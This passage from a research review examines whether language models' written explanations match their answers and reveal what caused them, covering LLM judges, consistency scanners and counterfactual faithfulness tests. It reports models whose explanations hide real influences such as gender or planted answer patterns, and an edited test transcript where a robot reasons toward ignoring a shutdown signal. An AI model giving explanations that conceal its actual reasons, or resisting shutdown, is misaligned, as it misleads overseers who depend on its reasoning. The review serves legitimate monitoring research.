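where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. The correction matters here because a judge that always answered "supports" would agree with a human on about 98% of these explanations and still have a kappa of 0. GPT-4o-mini clearly did better than that. But at the rates it reported, 150 random samples would include only three or four explanations that failed the check, so a single different verdict could have changed kappa considerably.

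Some judge models give almost every answer the same verdict. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, asked several models to grade answers to trivia questions against a list of accepted answers. DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B marked between 87.5% and 93.9% of answers correct, whichever of five models had written them. Qwen3-32B never marked more than 3.8% correct. Judging an explanation is a different task, and probably a harder one, so a high consistency rate from an unvalidated judge is weak evidence that explanations match answers.

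*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that reason about images using "strict accuracy", which counts an answer only if it is correct and agrees with the reasoning before it. Across five benchmarks, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.04% on ordinary accuracy and 45.24% on strict accuracy, so the reasoning failed to match about one in thirteen correct answers. Jia and colleagues report that this problem is especially common after intensive training that rewards only the final answer. However, MM-Eureka, a model trained with such rewards, had a smaller average gap (2.74 points) than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (3.80). Strict accuracy also ignores inconsistency in wrong answers, so it would miss a case like that of George Atzerodt.

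In an example from the same paper, a model had to find how many rhombuses make up a telescopic door 8 units wide, with sides of 0.4 units. It divided 8 by 0.4 to get 20, halved that to 10 for a mistaken reason, added 1 to get 11, and then stated without justification that the number should be 20. The answer of 20 is correct and matches the last line of the reasoning, but most of the steps lead to 11. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the explanation is consistent with the answer, depending on whether they check only its stated conclusion or follow its steps.

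### Six kinds of inconsistency

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) gave the judge explicit rules for such cases. The method searches existing transcripts of AI safety evaluations for reasoning that does not fit the answer. A transcript is consistent if "the answer reflects the priorities, conclusions, or direction that the reasoning established". It can be consistent even if the answer is wrong, or if the reasoning hedges or considers several options before settling on one.

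The judge first sets aside transcripts without an answer. It then checks the rest for six subtypes of inconsistency, in the order of the table, and assigns the first that applies. The last column gives the share of examples the judge identified in a test set described below.

| Subtype | What the judge looks for | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text restates the question or makes general remarks without working on the problem | 80% |
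| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions before the answer | 0% |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another | 75% |
| Reasoning abandonment | The reasoning raises specific points that the answer ignores | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced so specific an answer | 83% |

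The explanation points to a different answer in only some of these cases. It always does in a reversal, and it nearly does in the Atzerodt response. Absent or perfunctory reasoning gives the reader no basis for any answer, so Ovalle and colleagues would have marked it "inconclusive". Contradictory reasoning can occur even when the answer follows from the last statement in the explanation, as with the telescopic door.

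The test set contained 60 transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Santano left some unchanged and edited the reasoning or the answer in others to create a known inconsistency. In one, a warehouse robot decides in its reasoning to ignore a shutdown signal but accepts the shutdown in the edited answer. Claude Opus 4.6, used as the judge, flagged 71% of the inconsistent transcripts (recall), and 96% of the transcripts it flagged were inconsistent (precision). With the same instructions, recall was 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the choice of judge can greatly change the reported rate of inconsistency. Santano also used this test set to revise the instructions and choose the judge, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

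Santano then applied the scanner to three models. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions about a model's own situation. The highest was 26%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions asking at what stage of its development a model would encounter a given text. On the same questions, the rate was 15% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7% for gpt-oss-120b. In a third evaluation, the scanner flagged no transcripts, but there was only one per model.

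Most of the flagged cases involved absent or perfunctory reasoning. Santano suggests that multiple-choice questions lead models to treat reasoning as a formality, but the way providers expose reasoning may also explain some of these cases. Gemini returned a summary instead of its full reasoning trace, which can easily make the reasoning look perfunctory. In one DeepSeek V4 Pro case, the judge recorded absent reasoning, but the reasoning field was empty, so there was no explanation to compare with the answer.

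Individual verdicts are also open to question. In one transcript, gpt-oss-120b considers whether to advise a space mission on drilling that might kill organisms. It notes that it could offer general remarks on ethics, but decides on "a brief refusal" and does so. The judge called this reasoning abandonment because the answer lacked the general remarks, even though it followed the reasoning's final decision. Gemini more clearly reversed itself when asked where a fragment of build-system code probably came from. In the summary of its reasoning, it ends by favouring an evaluation, but it chose the option for pretraining.

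An imperfect judge also distorts the overall rate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of inconsistent transcripts, $r$ the share of those that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of consistent transcripts that it flags by mistake. The observed rate is then

$$q = r\pi + f(1 - \pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

If $r = 0.71$, as in Santano's test set, and the judge flags 3% of transcripts without flagging any consistent ones, the true rate of inconsistency is 4.2%. If it still flags 3% overall but wrongly flags 2% of consistent transcripts, the true rate is 1.4%, and about two thirds of the flags are mistakes. Santano treats findings for the subtypes the judge often misses as lower bounds, but that holds only if false alarms are rare. The judge recognised all 15 consistent transcripts in the test set, but 15 clear examples cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

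The high precision has the same limitation. More than half of the test transcripts were inconsistent by design, so the judge had few opportunities for false alarms. The same judge would have lower precision on real transcripts, where inconsistency is less common.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

Checking responses one at a time cannot show whether the model would have written much the same explanation for a different answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) studied this by comparing pairs of responses. The experiment used factual questions and documents containing a false answer, so the model had to choose between the document and what it had learned in training.

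The comparison covered 100 questions about obscure subjects in two conditions. In one, the model saw its earlier answer and then a document that contradicted it. In the other, it saw the document with a warning about possible errors and an instruction to answer from its own knowledge. Eight model configurations wrote their reasoning, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and then an answer. In 71 pairs, the same configuration followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other.

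Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that credited a source, such as "the document says" or "based on my knowledge", and compared pairs of the remaining reasoning using sentence embeddings, which represent texts as vectors whose similarity can be measured. The average similarity was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers and 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. Reasoning about two unrelated questions had a similarity of 0.140. The difference between opposite-answer and same-answer pairs was also small on a second measure, based on shared wording.

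For example, a document claimed that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. In both conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that he was a Japanese amateur astronomer who helped discover Comet Ikeya–Seki and taught guitar. In one response it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the document, while in the other it rejected the claim. Most of the text listed what the model knew about him, which did not depend on the answer.

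Only GPT-4o's reasoning was clearly less similar when its answer changed, by an average of 0.132 over 12 opposite-answer pairs. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, the reasoning included specific facts in one condition and a statement that it didn't know in the other. No other configuration showed a statistically reliable difference, but each had only 3 to 13 such pairs. Reasoning may also change in ways that don't appear in the explanation shown to the user. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, the internal trace varied more with the answer than the explanation did.

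Jeripity Venkata searched 2,263 responses that followed the document and confirmed only one whose reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong, so these results do not mean that the explanations contradicted the answers. Both findings can hold because a single sentence about which source to trust can determine the answer while the rest of the explanation stays the same. The comparison also removed some of the phrases that would have justified the choice, and two texts can have similar embeddings even when one negates the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of the reasoning text did not distinguish between the answers, but it cannot establish that the full explanations supported both equally well.

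Jeripity Venkata recommends that people monitoring models pay more attention to a model's expressed confidence than to its argument. On obscure questions, lower confidence was associated with following the document. But this relation differed between models and conditions, and for Claude it reversed when the instructions changed, so confidence ratings are not a dependable substitute for the argument.

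### Errors in finding the answer

Every consistency check requires identifying the model's answer, which is harder when a long reasoning trace mentions several options. Evaluation software usually extracts the answer with text-matching rules, such as searching for "the answer is" followed by a letter.

Jo and colleagues applied five answer-extraction rules to responses from five open reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rules often extracted different answers from the same response. In one response from Qwen3-32B, one rule found nothing, another took an answer from the middle of the reasoning trace, and a third returned the text of the chosen option instead of its letter. A fourth found the right letter. The fifth, which looked for the last single capital letter, returned a "C" that was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Questions that ask which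 option is incorrect caused further errors, because the rules could extract an option that the model had described as correct.

Jo and colleagues studied accuracy, but the same errors would cause false alarms in a consistency check. If the reasoning and the final answer both support option B but the software records C, the judge will correctly report that the reasoning does not support C, even though the model never gave that answer.

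Responses cut off by a token limit can also be mistaken for inconsistent ones. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses ended before the model had finished its reasoning, mostly because it had begun to repeat itself. A rule may still extract an answer letter from the unfinished text, and a judge would then report that the reasoning reaches no conclusion or a different one. These percentages are as large as many of the inconsistency rates that the judges reported, so keeping such responses could inflate the measured rate of disagreement between explanations and answers.

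As a remedy, Jo and colleagues propose giving the model its own response again, followed by "Answer:", and letting it state the answer briefly. On the MMLU responses where this method and the rules disagreed, human readers sided with the new method far more often. But it is less suitable for measuring consistency because, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, the regenerated answer can differ from one the model had stated explicitly. If the model rereads its birth dates and now answers "Andrew Johnson", the record will be consistent and will no longer show the original error. Regeneration can also supply an answer to a trace that never reached one. It would be safer to use regeneration to find doubtful cases, read those by hand, and report unfinished responses separately.

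### What a judge cannot see

Even a judge that made no mistakes could not tell whether the explanation played any part in producing the answer, because it would only be comparing two pieces of text. Under predict-then-explain, for example, InstructGPT's explanations on e-SNLI supported its labels 98.8% of the time, even though the model wrote each label before its explanation.

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation can influence the answer, but a judge still cannot tell whether it did. Suppose one model derived "contradiction" from its explanation about the orange seller, and another wrote the same explanation but chose its answer only from words in the input. The judge would see identical responses. To tell the models apart, someone would have to replace the explanation with "There is no information about where the woman is." Only the first model would then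 switch to "neutral".

Santano accepts this limit and describes consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a reasoning trace. This is reasonable if trusting a trace means relying on it as an argument for the answer. However, consistency is not necessary for faithfulness, because an explanation can correctly report what caused an answer without justifying it.

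## Experiments that alter the explanations in the prompt

Researchers study what a model learns from its demonstrations by changing them and measuring the effect on accuracy, because judging finished responses cannot show this. They add or remove explanations, attach them to the wrong examples, or put false steps in them. Mismatched pairs should lower accuracy if the model learns how explanations lead to labels, but they should work almost as well as correct pairs if it mainly picks up the format.

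### Early results with GPT-3 models

Ye and Durrett compared prompts without explanations to prompts with explanations before the answer (explain-then-predict) or after it (predict-then-explain). Each cell of the table lists the three accuracies in that order, in percent, averaged over three or five sets of demonstrations.

| Model | Synthetic puzzles | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
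| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

For the first three models, neither order was more accurate on every task. Putting the explanation first helped all three on HotpotQA but made all three less accurate on e-SNLI, by 15 points for InstructGPT. (One sentence in the paper gives InstructGPT's gain on HotpotQA as 56.8 to 59.4, but those are the e-SNLI figures.) Text-davinci-002 gained on every dataset when the explanation came first, by 4.7 to 14.9 points. Its gain on e-SNLI is uncertain because it was smaller than the standard deviation in accuracy between sets of demonstrations, which was 7.6 points. Ye and Durrett could not tell why this model benefited more, since OpenAI had not described how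 it differed from InstructGPT.

In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002 demonstrations that each had a question, an explanation and an answer. To test mismatched pairs, they shuffled one of these parts among the demonstrations and left the other two in place. The accuracy without shuffling is the one they report for MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems.

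| Part shuffled | Explanation fits the question | Explanation fits the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | 91.7% |
| Questions | no | yes | 73.8% |
| Explanations | no | no | 43.8% |
| Answers | yes | no | 17.0% |

Accuracy fell most when the explanation no longer led to the answer. On MultiArith, the model scored 78.7% with no examples, only the instruction to think step by step, and it scored lower with each of the three shuffled prompts. Shuffling the answers may have lowered accuracy more than shuffling the explanations because it also separated each question from its correct answer.

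The 17.0% could mean that the model reasoned correctly and then wrote an unrelated number, as the demonstrations did, or that its reasoning got worse too. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, but they print one example in which a mismatch seems to spread from a demonstration to the response. The demonstration sets up an equation about unsold pastries, never solves it, and gives the answer 29, which is the number of cookies in the question. Asked how long it takes to cook eight potatoes at six minutes each, the model copied the numbers from a different potato problem, wrote an equation with nothing to solve, and answered "72 minutes".

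The damage from shuffling may also depend on how the explanations end. Explanations of arithmetic usually end by stating the result, so shuffling them puts one number directly before a different answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted the reasoning for the test question itself. Corrupting the last step, which stated the answer, cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.29, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect. The mismatch between the two numbers may likewise have affected text-davinci-002 more than the break in the reasoning did.

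In prompts without explanations, correct labels had seemed much less important. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. They used six models, 26 datasets and two ways of scoring the labels. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Zhang and colleagues cite this result and argue that it may not apply to prompts with explanations. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks. A model that can already recognise sentiment only needs to learn which labels to use, but it still has to work out the answer to an arithmetic problem.

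A later experiment with open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families suggests that the number of bad demonstrations matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) falsified either the answers or the steps in the explanations, for example by swapping plus and minus signs, and left the other unchanged. With four or five demonstrations, neither change had much effect. With 40, both roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a task about calculating dates. In a third task, the model had to tell whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. False steps did little harm there, but false answers taught the models to reverse "yes" and "no". If a model still described the flips correctly while reversing its answers, its explanations would contradict those answers. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show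 how often this happened.

### Human, self-generated and external explanations

Dhaini and colleagues made the broadest comparison of explanations in prompts, testing GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks. These were e-SNLI, GSM8K, ECQA (commonsense multiple choice), SNARKS (picking which of two sentences is sarcastic), Boolean expressions, and Causal Judgment (whether a typical person would consider something the cause of an event). Each prompt had six demonstrations, drawn from questions the model had answered wrongly without demonstrations.

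The table gives percentage accuracy with randomly selected demonstrations, averaged over the four models and five runs. The last two columns show results with explanations written by the OpenAI models GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini.

| Benchmark | No explanations | Self-generated | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
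| SNARKS | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal Judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on the five benchmarks other than GSM8K, and that external explanations usually help the most. But the benefit is mainly on SNARKS and Boolean expressions. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the only two benchmarks with human explanations, no source of explanations beat the plain prompt by even one point.

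Some of the gain may also come simply from the model writing out its reasoning, since the plain examples showed none. When told to think step by step and given no demonstrations, the model scored 80.6% on Boolean expressions, 75.2% on SNARKS and 80.9% on GSM8K. The GSM8K score was higher than with any source of explanations in the table.

The comparison between sources has a flaw as well. The instructions put the answer first for self-generated explanations but the explanation first for the other sources. The sample prompts for self-generated explanations contradict their own instruction, because the demonstrations put the explanation first. A model that answers first cannot use its written steps to reach the answer, which matters most in arithmetic. Llama-70B scored 55.2% on GSM8K with its own explanations, against 87.1% and 88.9% with external ones, and the instructed order could account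 for much of that gap.

The explanation written for an example does not always imply the example's label. In a sample from e-SNLI, the premise is "A man dressed for cooler weather blows leaves", the hypothesis is "A man for cooler weather", and the label is "neutral". The human annotator wrote that the two descriptions mean the same thing, which supports "entailment". For this dataset, Dhaini and colleagues told the external models not to hint at the label. The resulting explanations may not support any particular label, which could be one reason Llama-70B scored 43.5% with o3-mini's explanations and 80.7% with human ones.

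### Explanations rewritten for the correct label

The demonstrations came from questions the model had got wrong, so its original explanations supported wrong answers. Dhaini and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct label and had it write a new explanation. This made the comparison with the human and external explanations fairer, since the people or models that wrote those also had the correct label. It also turned each demonstration into a correction of an error.

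The original explanations may have looked like the one GPT-4o-mini wrote for the expression "not False and not True or not True". The model correctly reduces the expression to False, then writes that it misunderstood the logic and concludes that the expression is True. The paper does not label this as an original explanation, but it reads as if it were written to fit a wrong answer already given.

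In a separate test, Dhaini and colleagues kept the original explanations. With randomly selected demonstrations, the rewritten ones gave higher accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over five benchmarks (the test left out GSM8K). The average hides large differences:

- On Boolean expressions, rewriting raised accuracy by 17.7 points.
- On e-SNLI and Causal Judgment, it raised accuracy by 6.7 and 2.9 points.
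- On SNARKS it made almost no difference, and on ECQA it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

If the prompts showed the correct labels in both cases, as the rest of the design implies, this experiment is the study's closest test of explanations that fit the question but not the label. Such explanations clearly hurt performance on tasks where the model has to follow rules step by step. They hurt it less or not at all on tasks where the model can often guess the answer from general knowledge.

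A rewritten explanation may not lead to the correct label, and Dhaini and colleagues do not report how often theirs did. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a suitable check, designed for explanations written to fit a student's wrong answer. A model continues from the reasoning with the answer hidden, and the check counts how often the model reaches the intended answer.

### Choosing demonstrations by faithfulness

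Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether faithful explanations make better demonstrations. They scored self-generated explanations with two metrics. The first averages three tests, and the second measures whether the model changes its answer after reading a version of the explanation edited to support a different answer. They then built prompts from either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples.

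The two metrics classified 50.4% of explanations differently, about as often as two independent coin tosses differ. Part of this disagreement depends on the threshold. The first metric was supposed to count the top quarter of scores as faithful, but for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, 158 of 250 explanations passed it and failed the second metric. Tied scores must have let many more than a quarter pass.

Choosing the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy over random selection by 1.0 point when faithfulness was measured with the first metric and by 0.9 with the second. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 and 4.1 points. Most of the 4.1-point loss came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 38.3 points. On the other five benchmarks, the least faithful explanations by the second metric gave an average accuracy of 73.7%, the highest of any selection method for self-generated explanations.

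Selection also changes which questions appear in the prompt, and this may matter more than the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues ran the same selected examples with the explanations removed. Accuracy was 71.3% and 71.1% for the two metrics, compared with 68.6% for randomly chosen examples. This gain of more than 2 points is larger than the gain from selection when the explanations were present. The choice of questions may also account for part of the largest single gain on the first metric, 35 points for Llama-70B on GSM8K, because that model gained 16.6 points from the selected examples without explanations.

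The word "faithful" is questionable here. A rewritten explanation supports a label the model did not choose, so it cannot describe why the model gave its answer. At most, the scores show how the model responds when it is given the explanation.

### Swapping explanations between examples

For the swapping test, Dhaini and colleagues kept the examples that ranked highest on the first metric, with their labels, but replaced each explanation with one from elsewhere in the same dataset, which is the same change as shuffling the explanations in the arithmetic experiment. The table compares accuracy in percent when these examples have no explanations, their own explanations or swapped ones. The swapped figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

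| Benchmark | No explanations | GPT-4o-mini, own | GPT-4o-mini, swapped | o3-mini, own | o3-mini, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 59.3 |
| SNARKS | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Boolean | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Causal Judgment | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 65.8 |

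Swapping explanations written by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini lowered accuracy in every case, by an average of 10.2 points for GPT-4o-mini's and 6.4 for o3-mini's. Swapping human explanations lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on e-SNLI but made no real difference on ECQA. Swapping self-generated explanations lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, but raised it by 6.3 on SNARKS.

Swapped explanations gave worse results than no explanations on ECQA, e-SNLI, Causal Judgment and GSM8K, but better results on SNARKS and Boolean expressions. Part of the benefit on those last two benchmarks therefore does not depend on matching, probably because any explanation in the demonstrations leads the model to write one of its own before answering.

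Results with explanations from a different dataset support the same conclusion. These explanations lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 2.9 to 11.3 points. But when the prompt paired Boolean expressions with explanations of why a sentence was sarcastic, accuracy fell only 9.0 points, from about 91% to about 82%, still well above the 73.2% without explanations.

These losses are much smaller than the 48 points that text-davinci-002 lost in 2022. On GSM8K, the benchmark most like MultiArith, swapping external explanations lowered scores by 2.3 and 4.8 points. Newer models may depend less on demonstrations for arithmetic, although the prompts and problems also differed. All four models that Dhaini and colleagues tested date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models.

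### What accuracy leaves out

Altering the explanations in the prompt shows how much a model's accuracy depends on demonstrations whose explanations match their answers. But accuracy can stay the same even if the model's own explanations stop matching its answers.

In two of the responses that Dhaini and colleagues print, Llama-70B behaved very differently after the same six mismatched demonstrations, which paired ECQA questions with explanations from e-SNLI. Asked what it is called to cook slowly on a grill, the model explained what a barbecue is and answered correctly. Asked what sanctions did to a school's efforts to change, it wrote about a woman checking her baggage at an airport, then incorrectly chose "avoid". This response would have counted as a success if the model had happened to choose the right option. In another sample, the explanations in several demonstrations ended in one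 Boolean value while the labels gave the other, but GPT-4o-mini still evaluated the new expression correctly and gave the matching label. Dhaini and colleagues did not count how often each kind of response occurred.

Ye and Durrett measured both accuracy and consistency, but they changed the order of explanation and label rather than mismatching them. On the synthetic puzzles, all four models were more consistent when the label came first. That order raised OPT's accuracy from 30.0% to 39.6% but lowered text-davinci-002's from 86.0% to 81.6%, so whether accuracy rose or fell did not indicate how consistency changed. To measure both after swapping explanations, researchers could apply Ovalle and colleagues' consistency test to the responses.

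## Tests of whether the explanation shows what produced the answer

An explanation can support a model's answer and still leave out what caused it. This can mislead people who use explanations to predict how the model will behave in other cases. If a model recommends a job candidate and its explanation lists only skills, a reader will assume that it would also recommend an equally skilled candidate of another gender. Researchers test that assumption by changing the input.

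Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model preferred B 74% of the time. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred A, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations in more than 80% of its responses mentioned traits or skills, but none mentioned gender.

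In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used biased prompts to show that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in the demonstrations so that the correct one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, even when (A) was wrong, and wrote reasoning that argued for (A) without mentioning the pattern. Biased prompts lowered accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points.

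Newer models follow such planted cues less often, but reasoning models can still give misleading explanations when no cue is planted. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each choice comes from a single response, so chance may have affected the results, but a reader who believed the first explanation would have expected the model to continue straight both times.

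An explanation that cites real evidence may still not identify what produced the answer. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that simple linear classifiers found most predictive. When R1's label was correct, its explanations mentioned more of the words that favoured the label and fewer that counted against it. But on a set of news articles, R1's accuracy was 84.75% after the top supporting words were removed and 85.37% after random words were removed, so it mostly didn't need the supporting words. Patil therefore describes the method as a comparison with outside evidence, not a direct test of faithfulness.

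### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced a test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They insert a word into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the word.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on e-SNLI. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man could be sweeping inside. When Siegel and colleagues added "greyish" before "building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Each explanation supports its label, but the second does not mention "greyish",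 which was the only change to the input.

For the $i$-th insertion, let $I_i = 1$ if the answer changes and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i = 1$ if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The 2023 test measures how often explanations mention the words that changed the answer:

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole input into every explanation, which would tell a reader nothing about which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the correlation between the two quantities:

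$$\phi = \operatorname{corr}(E, I)$$

The score is positive only if explanations mention the words that changed the answer more often than the words that did not. An earlier version, from 2024, used the size of the shift in the label probabilities instead of $I_i$. That shift is 0.94 in the "greyish" example. Across the experiments, the simpler score accounted for 92% of the variance in the earlier one, and it works with services that do not return probabilities.

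The researchers tested 75 models on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. In ComVE, the model has to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. Each prompt had ten demonstrations, and the models used greedy decoding. The researchers made 20,000 insertions per dataset, adding adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs.

The correlation depends heavily on how many insertions matter. Write $T$ for the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, $F$ for the share of other inserted words that they mention, and $k$ for the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then

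$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T - F)}{\sqrt{(Tk + F)\,\big((1 - T)k + 1 - F\big)}}.$$

On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The invented figures below show what this does to short and long explanations.

| Explanations | $T$ | $F$ | $\phi$ if 1.4% of insertions matter | $\phi$ if half of them matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.60 |

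The long explanations are better if half of the insertions matter but worse if very few do, because mentions of irrelevant words then greatly outnumber the useful ones. Siegel and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher when they asked it to be concise. They therefore ask instruction-tuned models for explanations of five lengths, plot $T$ against $F$ for each, and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The area is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. The two rows of the table together would give an area of about 0.83.

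Larger models scored higher on this measure within each family, and all the scores rose with accuracy. The tasks may have made high scores easy to get. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, the reason people find most plausible may also be the best way to reach the answer. A model trained to write plausible explanations could then score well even if they didn't describe how it reached its answers.

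The test also misses some causes. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting another doesn't change the answer, even if the model relies on both. The check for $E_i$ only matches the inserted word or a form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts explanations that dismiss the word as irrelevant.

### The effect of order

Siegel and colleagues had the models write explanations either before or after the answer. Averaged over datasets and prompts, they found that explanations written before the answer were no more faithful, even though they could influence it. Explaining first usually did not improve accuracy either. The researchers suggest that the models did not need to reason in advance on these tasks, so the result may not hold for mathematics, where written steps help much more.

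An explanation can influence the answer and still leave out part of what caused that answer. Suppose the word "greyish" makes a model write that the man must be outdoors, and this sentence then leads it to answer "entailment". The explanation doesn't mention "greyish", even though that word changed the answer.

### Changing a concept

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a patient's age, rather than single words. Matton and colleagues therefore measure how much each concept in a question affects the answer and compare this with how often the explanations imply that the concept affected it.

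GPT-4o first lists the concepts in a question and writes edited versions in which one concept is missing or has a different value. The model under test answers the original and each edited version 50 times. If $x$ is the original question and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the version that changes concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$, the causal effect of the concept is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|} \sum_{c' \in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big),$$

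where $V'$ is the set of alternative values and $Y$ is the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the edit leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and grows as the distributions move apart. The effect that the explanations imply, $\mathrm{EE}(x, C)$, is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and edited questions. GPT-4o judges this too. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two quantities across its concepts:

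$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \operatorname{corr}\big(\mathrm{CE}(x, \cdot),\, \mathrm{EE}(x, \cdot)\big)$$

Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, and a question may contain only a few concepts. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

One of their test sets consisted of 30 questions sampled from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and edited versions that each removed one concept. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, is alert and oriented on arrival, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive-behavioural therapy, in-patient psychiatric therapy, antidepressants and appetite stimulants. The table shows three of the concepts.

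| Concept | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: implied by explanations | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: implied by explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

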